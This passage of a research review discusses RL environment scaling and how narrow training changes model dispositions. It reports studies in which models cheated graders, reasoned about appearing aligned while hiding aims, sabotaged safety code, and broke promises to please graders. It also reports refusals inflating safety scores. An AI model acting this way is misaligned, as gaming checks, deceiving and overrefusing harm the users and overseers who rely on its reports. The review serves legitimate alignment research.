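Here $z_{1:H}$ is the record of the model's actions and observations over $H$ steps, $\pi$ is a way of choosing actions, and $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula uses the $\pi$ that makes this distance largest. If two shopping sites run on different code but always respond identically, the distance is zero and the model learns nothing new from the second.

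A distance above zero doesn't guarantee a useful difference, though. The wall colours that Liu's team added to its descriptions would be enough to produce a distance above zero. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that measuring diversity, complexity and realism is under-researched. The number of environments in a paper is therefore a poor guide to how varied they are.

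### The same amount of practice, spread more widely

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, tested whether a fixed number of programming problems teaches more when it comes from several environments. A language model wrote problems of four kinds. Suppose a short program doubles a number and adds 1:

- In induction, the model sees inputs with their outputs, such as 2 with 5, and writes the program.
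- In deduction, it sees the program and the input 4, and predicts the output, 9.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 11, and finds an input that produces it, 5.
- In fuzzing, it sees the program and a test, such as whether the output stays below 100, and finds a valid input that fails the test. The number 50 would do.

The team ran RL on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with either 20,000 induction problems or 5,000 of each kind. The model trained on the mixture scored higher on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On new programming problems, it had a slightly lower pass@1 but a higher pass@10. In mathematics, the mixture also led to better scores than 25,000 real contest problems did, for both Qwen and a Llama model of the same size. Increasing the contest problems to 81,000 did not produce the same gain, and Qwen's scores still levelled off early. The paper plots these results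 without exact scores, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Something other than variety could explain the higher mathematics scores. Deduction and abduction require the model to work through a calculation in text, which is much like doing mathematics, and the single-environment run used only induction. RL on 20,000 deduction problems might have raised the scores just as much. Nearly any RL also improves Qwen models at mathematics, so a gain in law or medicine would have been more convincing evidence of broader ability.

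*CUA-Gym* (2026) separated variety from quantity more cleanly, using simulated computer applications. One model learned from 3,000 successful attempts in 10 environments, another from 3,000 in 80 environments, and a third from 6,000 in the same 80. Increasing either the number of environments or the amount of data helped when the other was held fixed. But the models learned by imitating Claude Sonnet 4.6, because repeating the comparison with RL would have cost too much.

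Two other results are weaker than they sound. *Forge* (2026) trained models on hard optimisation problems and presents the benefit of variety as striking, but training on ten types of problem gave an average of 53.6 on unrelated tests, compared with 53.0 for the same amount of data from three types. That difference could easily be chance. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that tool-use scores rose as the number of environments went from 50 to 75 and then to 85. It inferred diminishing returns from the smaller gain at the last step, but that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the step before.

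### DeepSeek's generated tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) tested generated environments with a much larger model. An AI agent builds each environment from a category such as travel planning:

1. It collects relevant data from the internet and stores them in a database.
2. It writes tools, which are small functions for looking things up.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution that can reach the data only through the tools, and a program that checks answers.
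4. It revises the solution or the checker until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder, adding tools if necessary.

In one example, a traveller leaving Hangzhou wants a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a program can easily check a finished plan.

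DeepSeek then ran RL on the tasks and kept only those its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, about 5 per cent of the tasks it used to train the model as an agent. The tasks were hard for other models too. In single attempts at a sample of 50, GPT-5 succeeded 62 per cent of the time and an earlier DeepSeek model 12 per cent.

RL on the generated tasks alone substantially raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. RL on search and code alone did not improve these scores. The benchmarks contained tools the model had not practised with, so it must have learned something about using unfamiliar tools.

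However, looking up a hotel with a function is much more like looking up an airline booking than like editing code. The generated tasks may have helped because they resembled the benchmarks, regardless of how many environments there were. Repeating the experiment with 100 environments instead of 1,827 would help to separate the effect of this resemblance from the effect of the number of environments.

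*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a similar pattern with about 2,000 tasks from *Agent World Model*. RL raised scores by 7.8 points on a general tool-use benchmark and by 9.8 on simulated retail customer service. Gains on four tests of mathematics, science, programming and following instructions ranged from 0.5 to 3 points. Training in the generated environments mainly improved tool use, with no visible harm to other skills.

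### One general-purpose environment

A developer could train a model in one environment that suits almost any task instead of building many environments. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and a command for finishing. They used RL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about documents such as encyclopedia articles, fiction and news. They stored the documents as files, sometimes among irrelevant ones, so the model had to find what it needed. For comparison, they trained other versions with the documents in the prompt, on mathematics problems, or on software tasks.

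The table gives the average score across mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following, with and without access to the computer. The last column gives the score on SWE-bench Verified.

| RL tasks | Six subjects, with computer | Six subjects, without | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Mathematics | 34.1 | 31.2 | 15.2 |
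| Software | 26.3 | 30.1 | 17.4 |
| Documents in the prompt | 31.4 | 30.4 | 16.2 |
| Documents as files | 36.1 | 31.2 | 12.8 |

Training on questions about files raised the model's average score with the computer by 10 points. Much of this gain came from learning to use the computer at all. Before training, the model scored lower with the computer than without it and took an average of 23.7 turns per task, many of them pointless. After training, it took 7.0. Its average score without the computer rose by only about 1.5 points. A larger Qwen model that already used the computer well gained 12.2 points on long documents, but its scores with the computer in the other five subjects changed by less than 3 points.

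The content of the tasks mattered a great deal, even though the environment's rules stayed the same. Training on mathematics problems worked almost as well as training on questions about files, while training on software tasks hardly changed the six-subject average. An environment that allows almost anything could therefore still produce a fairly narrow model.

### Fewer tasks with better graders

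A large collection of environments may contain many faulty ones. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, a public set of about 15,000 generated tasks in which a model works through a command line. More than 60 per cent had at least one fault, such as weak tests or tests that did not match the instructions. The team removed the faulty tasks and those that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500.

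Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average gain from RL with the training recipe, called River, was 106 per cent larger than the gain from the full TMax set on one terminal benchmark and 30 per cent larger on another. The TMax scores come from its makers' report, so differences in how the two teams ran their experiments may explain part of the gap.

Yao and colleagues also sorted the remaining tasks into eight domains and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some or all of them. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks solved.

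| Domains used for RL | All tasks | Data tasks | Numerical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 29.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 53.8 | 69.7 |
| 6 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 69.7 |

Training on only about 800 tasks from two domains, debugging and systems, produced nearly four-fifths of the overall improvement from training on all eight domains. It also improved performance on data and numerical tasks, which were not in the two-domain training set. The test had only about 300 tasks, so the small differences between four, six and eight domains mean little. The lower score with two domains may reflect the smaller number of training tasks as much as the lack of variety. Even on systems tasks, which it was trained on, the two-domain model solved 46.4 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for the eight-domain model.

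River calls each TMax task an environment because it has its own files and tests, but all the tasks use a command line. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, TMax is closer to many tasks under one set of rules. The results suggest that developers can discard a large share of such tasks if the rest have sound graders, but they provide little evidence about whether a model needs practice under different rules.

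Yao and colleagues think training carried over between domains because RL mainly teaches habits, such as inspecting files before acting or abandoning an approach that keeps failing, while pretraining and fine-tuning supply the specific skills. To test this, they tried to use a record of the model's work to predict whether it had solved the task. Given one solved and one failed attempt, a predictor based on habits would rank the solved one higher 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for a predictor based on the skills used and 50 per cent for guessing.

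A habit can accompany success without causing it. When the team rewarded the model for checking its work before finishing, it checked more often but did not perform better overall. A small penalty for steps that nearly repeated earlier ones did help. The penalty is a modest example of Patel's second response, because the model learned more from the same tasks.

Variety did matter in the fine-tuning data used before RL. The team fine-tuned one model on 13,600 demonstrations of a narrow range of skills and another on the same number covering a wider range. The two models scored about the same before RL, but after identical RL the second scored much higher. This would make sense if RL teaches a model to combine skills, because the second model started with more of them.

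### When extra environments get in the way

Adding environments can even lower performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that work from images, using a pool of 200 environments and a fixed amount of compute. Performance fluctuated as they added environments and sometimes fell, perhaps partly because each new environment left less compute for training on the others.

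Environments also seem to interfere with one another. Models each trained in a single environment averaged 48.4, while one model trained on the mixture averaged 43.2, a loss of 10.7 per cent. When text descriptions of the same situations replaced the images, the loss was only 1.3 per cent. This smaller loss agrees with the findings of Xi and colleagues, whose model learned five text environments together with little difficulty.

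Zhu and colleagues then chose environments one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda_1\,(\text{new abilities}) - \lambda_2\,(\text{overlap}) - \lambda_3\,(\text{conflict})$$

The $\lambda$s are weights that the researchers set. Overlap is high if an environment requires much the same abilities as one already chosen. Conflict is high if training in the two environments would push the model's parameters in opposite directions. Training on the 30 environments selected this way gave better results than training on the whole pool.

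On this evidence, the number of environments matters less than their quality or variety. The evidence for quality is the most direct, because a bad grader can reward the wrong behaviour however many environments there are. Difficulty is part of quality. Sancaktar and colleagues trained each model on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty and got the best balance from medium ones, which another model solved about half the time. Easy problems raised scores quickly, but mainly on easy tests, and hard ones gave the model too few successes to learn from. Variety probably helps when it adds abilities the model will need, but most of the tests are close to the training tasks, so they don't show how far the benefit extends.

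### The blind spots of a generator

According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), the technical reports for five leading Chinese models, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, indicate that synthetic data form the core of the models' RL for agents. The developers have not released the data, so outsiders cannot inspect them for gaps.

A task generator can omit a requirement without anyone noticing. In DeepSeek's procedure, one agent writes the task, the solution and the checker. Requiring the solution to pass catches programming errors, but it misses any misunderstanding that the solution and checker share. The Hangzhou traveller asks for a new city every day but sets no limit on travel time. A plan that put the traveller on trains for most of the holiday could therefore earn full marks, and a model that practised on thousands of such tasks might learn to ignore requirements that a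 customer would consider too obvious to mention.

Filtering tasks by the model's own success has a similar drawback. Dropping tasks that DeepSeek's model failed 100 times removes impossible tasks, but also those that expose the model's greatest weaknesses. Filtering on GPT-5.4's failures in River has the same effect.

Sancaktar and colleagues used a generator that produced mostly easy problems. A model trained only on these matched the overall programming score of one trained on real problems, but most of its gain was on easy test problems, and its performance on medium ones fell. The researchers could correct this because they had measured the problems' difficulty. A tendency that nobody thinks to measure, such as a generator always stating the customer's wishes in full, would be harder to find.

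Outside material can reduce the problem. When the team had the generator start from random pieces of public code instead of solutions to contest problems, it produced more varied problems, and adding them to real ones improved programming scores more. The generator still determined which problem came from each piece of code. To test directly for inherited blind spots, researchers could generate environments with several models, train a separate model on each set, and compare the trained models' mistakes. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

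### One algorithm for every stage

Sutskever's contrast between pretraining and RL assumes that they are separate stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, replaced them with a single procedure in which the model always learns to predict text. Some of the text comes from ordinary documents, and some consists of the model's own successful attempts at graded tasks. The quantity to reduce is

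$$-\sum_s \lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\lambda_s$ is the share of source $s$, $x$ is a prompt, which is empty for ordinary documents, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $y$. Ordinary text has a weight of 1. A successful attempt has a weight of one divided by the success rate on that problem, and a failed attempt has a weight of zero. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success therefore has a weight of 4. Conventional training is the special case in which one source at a time has the whole share.

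The team pretrained a model with 124 million parameters and taught it logic puzzles. Mixing worked solutions into both pretraining and RL gave higher final accuracy than the best staged run, including on puzzles larger than any in training. It also preserved more of what the model had learned from ordinary text. Staged training was more accurate at intermediate amounts of compute.

An experiment on models with 760 million parameters offers some support for Patel's second response. Mixing up to 5 per cent of general mid-training text into RL on mathematics barely changed accuracy in mathematics but lowered it in programming. All the models then had the same RL on programming. Those trained with some general text started behind the staged model, which had none, but finished ahead of it. The models were very small, and most runs used RL on only one kind of task.

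Developers who merge the stages still have to write or buy the graded tasks and decide how much of each source to use at every point in training. Song and colleagues found no mixture or schedule that was best for everything. The difference Sutskever described therefore comes from the training material rather than the algorithm.

RL on ordinary text would avoid most of the work of designing tasks. The model could reason about a passage before predicting the next words, then earn a reward if they matched the original. The answer would come from the passage, as in pretraining, but the developer would still choose the documents and the words to predict. The reward would also favour the author's wording over equally good alternatives. The questions that Cheng and colleagues used are a compromise, since they are about ordinary documents but each has its own answer.

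### Tasks from user sessions

DeepSeek has also started to base some of its tasks on people's work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that its agent prompts came from the internet or from language models, not from user interactions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes coding environments built partly from the sessions of employees and outside partners. DeepSeek keeps sessions with very complex tasks or poor results and removes near-duplicates. Employees also submit failures from other kinds of work, and DeepSeek turns these failures into single-turn and multi-turn environments.

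People doing their own work now choose the problems, but DeepSeek's filters determine which ones enter training. For the coding tasks, another agent then rebuilds the files, removes anything that would give away the solution, and writes the task description and tests, so it still determines what counts as success. Keeping the failures helps correct for people's tendency to ask an assistant for things it can already do. But DeepSeek's staff and partners are probably more skilled and patient than most users, and their requests may be clearer.

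Such sessions could include Sutskever's two-bug conversation. A grader could require both bugs to be gone at the end, so the model would have to remember the first complaint while dealing with the second. This might fix the fault whether it came from a lack of long exchanges in training or from single-mindedness. Developers don't seem to have published a study comparing RL on real sessions with RL on the same number of generated tasks, which would be the best test of whether users choose better tasks than generators produce.

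## How narrow training changes a model's general conduct

The model in Sutskever's two-bug story can fix either bug, so its problem is how it behaves, not a lack of skill. A model's capabilities are what it can do when clearly asked, and its dispositions are what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. For example, a model may be able to write secure code but still leave security holes whenever nobody mentions security. It may also cite a medical study that it could identify as nonexistent if asked, because the user seems to want the citation.

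Narrow training often adds little capability elsewhere, as Xi's team found, but it can change a model's dispositions more broadly. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, used RL to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate, and a player earns more by betraying a cooperative partner than by cooperating. The model learned to betray its partner. Afterwards it also behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, where one player alone decides how to split some money, and on two other tests of social preferences.

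One likely reason is that a model needs far less information to learn a new disposition than a new capability. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained were too few to encode arithmetic, but more than enough to encode something like "write longer answers" or "put yourself first".

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning at odds with what developers and users want. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Emergent misalignment is the spread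 of such conduct from a narrow kind of bad behaviour to unrelated situations.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the fine-tuned model no longer gave misaligned answers. Learning to write insecure code therefore did not cause the wider change on its own. The change seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant, since either a teacher's helper or a saboteur could have written the same code.

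The size of the effect depends on the questions and on the model. On a larger set of questions, the rate was about 6 per cent, and most other models changed less than GPT-4o did. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on deliberately bad examples. A developer running RL would not do this on purpose, but a faulty grader could have a similar effect by rewarding the model for cheating.

### Conduct after reward hacking

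MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making the program exit with a success signal before the tests have run. They then trained the model with RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models and knew to be vulnerable to such tricks.

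At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, its conduct also worsened in ways that no grader had rewarded. When the researchers asked it about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they gave it ordinary coding work on a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

Three measures reduced the wider misalignment. The first was to prevent the cheating. The second was to make safety training more varied, because training on ordinary conversations improved the model's conduct in conversation but left much of the misconduct in tasks where it acted on its own. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90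 per cent. As with the security class, the prompt gave the same behaviour a more innocent description.

MacDiarmid's team taught the model about reward hacks in advance and chose environments where those hacks worked, so the study is better evidence of what reward hacking can lead to than of how often RL produces it. EleutherAI's models had no such preparation and were slow to learn hacks.

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from detected hacks but confined that learning to a designated set of parameters, which they deleted after training. This could also prevent hacks the monitor had missed, while still letting the model learn the intended task. They tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

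### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

If bad conduct spreads from one domain to others, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They listed fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations to test each trait in one of twelve domains, with a rubric for grading the response.

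In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants brighter lights on 620 robots before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes. This would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. The rubric favours finding a workaround, or updating a few idle robots with a plan for undoing the change, over updating the whole fleet. A flat refusal would not be a good answer either.

The team ran RL on two copies of the same model with equal compute. One trained on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. The other trained on the same mix with 5 per cent replaced by conversations about beneficial traits. On new conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 and the first scored 0.406. The team then compared them on 53 other tests of deception, reward hacking, safety, health advice and similar matters. The second model did better on 44 of these, significantly so on 30, and did significantly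 worse on 3. Its average advantage over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The paper does not list the nine tests on which it failed to improve, so readers can't tell whether they have anything in common.

A further experiment is closer to Betley's in reverse. The 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health, and the team mostly tested the model on other things. It beat the ordinary model on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. Four of the results outside health were as follows, with higher scores meaning better conduct:

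| Test | Standard RL | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could be due to chance. The first is large and hard to explain by overlap in content, because advice about medicines has little to do with whether a programming task is possible. The model may have learned to admit when it cannot do what someone asks. Transfer also worked in the other direction. A model trained on beneficial traits, without any health or science conversations, improved on tests of health advice. In a shorter account of the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the health result surprised them at first and partly inspired the work.

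To find out whether the conversations or the rewards were responsible, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Training on conversations about difficult situations was therefore not enough to change the model's conduct.

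### How much of the improvement is refusal

A model can avoid saying anything harmful by refusing to answer. The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9 per cent of the time on the conduct tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the ordinary model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. On a test of whether a model encourages people to depend on it emotionally, refusals rose from 7 to 40 per cent, and the score reached a perfect 1.000.

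Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this by comparing only cases where both models answered. The model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most of the gain came from the seven tests that measure the traits it was trained on, where its average advantage was 0.20, compared with about 0.06 on the other thirteen.

| Test, cases in which both models answered | Standard RL | Beneficial-trait RL |
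|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (a practised trait) | 0.281 | 0.483 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 |
| Medical questions | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| Not using tools deceptively | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Not scheming against the developer | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 |

Some of the broader improvement is real, and some comes from refusing more often. On the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, the advantage disappears when refusals are excluded. The study's average gain is 9.1 points, but it is only 3.6 on the 16 tests built from real user traffic.

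The training did not seem to make the model less capable. It scored 30.5 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software work, compared with 23.4 for the ordinary model, although it had practised fewer standard tasks. Perhaps a model that is less inclined to cheat writes more working code, much as Yao's team found that good habits were associated with success in terminal tasks. The gap may also come from chance differences between the two training runs, which the error bars don't measure because they reflect only variation between test questions. The variants with and without health conversations make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but it could still explain individual results.

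Outside researchers have since tried to repeat the experiment with open models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, ran 100 steps of GRPO on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, using their own conversations because OpenAI had not released its data. The model improved in domains it had not practised and on other conduct tests, and it got better at resisting prompts to misbehave. Results on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small, were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that the models had less room to improve because they already behaved well. Either explanation would mean that the benefit to conduct depends on the starting model, as the benefit to capability does.

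### Working for the grader

Reward-seeking is a disposition to work out what the grader rewards and act on it. It is hard to detect because a model trying to please the grader behaves like one trying to help the user whenever the grader rewards helping the user. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI found a way to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

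Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text, using a different set for each copy. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used documents rather than the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the prompt, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

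The table shows how often two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Both came from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

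The difference between the rates matters more than the rates themselves, because all the documents discuss honesty and may have led the models to reason about it more. At the later checkpoint, whether the model kept its promises depended largely on what it predicted would score well.

A second experiment used trivial preferences, such as one for double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as RL went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, its behaviour changed comparatively little over training. This is evidence that RL had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more easily swayed by documents. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model shows in particular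 kinds of situations. A model could show it in tasks that resemble its RL environments but not in ordinary chat.

Reward hacking seems to strengthen the disposition. The change in beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

These results support Sutskever's more whimsical explanation, that RL makes models too single-minded. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose because it was striking, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but the surrounding data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to ignore the user. The model in the two-bug story could be doing something similar if its training rewarded it for resolving the latest complaint.

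Reward-seeking is also harder to correct than an ordinary bad habit. If developers find that a model lies in some situation, they can add that situation to training and reward honesty there. A reward-seeking model would then be honest in that situation because it had learned that honesty is rewarded there, but it might still lie when it thought it wasn't being graded.

### How RL makes a trait more common

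Højmark's experiment shows that a disposition can grow during RL, but developers would also like to know why. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several RL pipelines and models. They want developers to be able to find and remove the pressure that produced a bad trait.

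The *Beam* report has its own, simpler formula for predicting how common a behaviour will become. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one batch of GRPO training changes the behaviour's log-weight by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar A$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, $\bar A$ is the average advantage of those attempts, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The log-weight determines how likely the model is to produce the behaviour rather than the alternatives.

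Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common because it accompanies success, even when the grader doesn't score it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at fixing a bug, and in four of them it declares that the fix is certain to work. Three of those four pass the tests, compared with two of the other six, because the model tends to be confident when it is right. Half of all attempts pass, so in GRPO each pass has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The average advantage is (3 − 1) / 4, or +0.50, for the confident attempts and (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33, for the others. Confident declarations therefore gain 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.20, times a constant, and attempts without them lose the same amount. This raises the log-odds of a confident declaration by 0.40 times the constant, although the grader only runs the code. A model that has become more boastful in this way may also boast in other situations.

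In general, if $g$ is the gap between the two averages, here 0.83, the log-odds $L$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ is tiny when a behaviour is rare, so the behaviour grows very slowly at first even if it gets more reward. The table shows how long a behaviour takes to reach half of all attempts if the reward gap stays constant, with the other constants set so that $2\kappa\eta g = 1$. The last column uses the simple selection model from the earlier example of a shortcut competing with a general method. In that model, the log-odds of the higher-reward behaviour rise at a constant rate. The columns use different units of time, so figures are comparable only within each column.

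| Share before RL | Time to reach 50%, Beam formula | Time to reach 50%, simple selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 2% | 57 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 13 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 1.1 |

A behaviour that starts at 1 per cent takes 22 times as long as one that starts at 25 per cent under the Beam formula, but only about four times as long in the simple model. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes the same tendency as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If real training works this way, a model's conduct before RL strongly influences which dispositions RL strengthens.

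The *Beam* report cites other developers who found that most safety-related behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the report's own training runs, the fine-tuned model was a useful guide to behaviour after RL, but RL could still make a behaviour far more or less common. Predictions that combined how common a behaviour was with how much reward it earned were more accurate when compared with the results of 318 training runs.

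Adding environments to broaden a model can also encourage reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader checks and aims for that. A trick that works in only one of 100 equally common environments can help in about 1 per cent of attempts, whereas working out what the grader checks can help in nearly all of them. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to become the dominant strategy, and enough variety allows this even if reward-seeking starts out very rare. For the same reason, variety should favour honest general methods, such as tracing a bug to its cause, so the toy model doesn't imply that developers should keep training narrow. But a model could perform well in many environments because it has become good at working out what graders check.

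### Text about AI

Pretraining text contains novels, news and forum arguments about how AI systems behave, and a model may draw on them when it acts as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models with different amounts of such text. Adding documents about AI behaving badly made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about AI behaving well reduced the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

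What the documents explain may also matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe another 2026 study, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which found that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct improved a model's behaviour in new situations more than demonstrations alone. Some of the benefit survived RL. Both studies found that text can have a lasting influence, but neither result guarantees that this influence would survive much longer RL. By the Beam formula, a disposition should last if it doesn't reduce the model's reward and fade if it regularly does. Honesty learned from text would therefore be at risk in an environment where false claims of success fool the grader.

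Further training on text can also undo dispositions after RL. Højmark's team changed how often o3 kept its promises by training it on invented documents, and the later of the two checkpoints was more sensitive to this training. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to undo good conduct by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. A model that had not yet had RL got much worse on questions unrelated to health, and its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36. The model trained on beneficial traits lost only 0.08 on that test, although its health advice worsened nearly as much as the other model's on one of the two health tests. This comparison can't show that the traits were responsible, because any long period of RL might have made the model's conduct harder to change.

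The same study compared the two RL-trained models with each other, which is fairer because both had the same amount of RL. When prompts told them to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while that of the model trained on beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both improved by similar amounts when a prompt asked for careful advice, so the second model had not simply stopped following instructions.

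### Character and selection

*The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) offers one explanation for why narrow training changes a model's general conduct. A model learns characters from text, because to predict a novel or an argument it has to work out what kind of person is speaking and what that person would do next. Later training settles on one character for the assistant. On this view, a model trained to insert security holes into code becomes more like a malicious person, who would also give malicious advice.

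The security class and inoculation prompting results are the best behavioural evidence for this explanation, because in both the model's actions stayed much the same while their meaning changed. Studies of activity inside the network also support it. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI research that found patterns of activity corresponding to toxic characters. Strengthening those patterns made models misbehave across many tasks. Another OpenAI study found that training on bad advice suppressed patterns associated with a helpful assistant, and that restoring them brought good conduct back.

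The other explanation is that RL strengthens whatever leads to reward, so a disposition spreads because it was useful in training. This explains reward-seeking well. The later o3 checkpoint broke its promises 87 per cent of the time or 9 per cent of the time depending on what its grader preferred, whereas a model with a settled honest character should keep its promises regardless. Reinforcement alone does not explain well why Anthropic's cheating model sabotaged safety research, because the sabotage earned no reward. Something else must link cheating to sabotage, and pretraining text is the most plausible source of that link.

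The explanations are compatible, and both are probably needed. RL determines which behaviour becomes more common, and what the model learned from text affects which other behaviours change with it. The experiment that rewarded helpfulness instead of beneficial traits fits this account, because training on the same conversations had a clear effect only when the grader rewarded beneficial traits.

The word "character" may still suggest that models behave more consistently than they do. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 conduct tests to see whether models that did well on one test also did well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, where 1 would mean that every test ranked the models identically. A single common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance. Even the results of two reward hacking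 tests, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not match closely. Good conduct on one test is therefore weak evidence of good conduct on another, though this may not hold for other companies' models.

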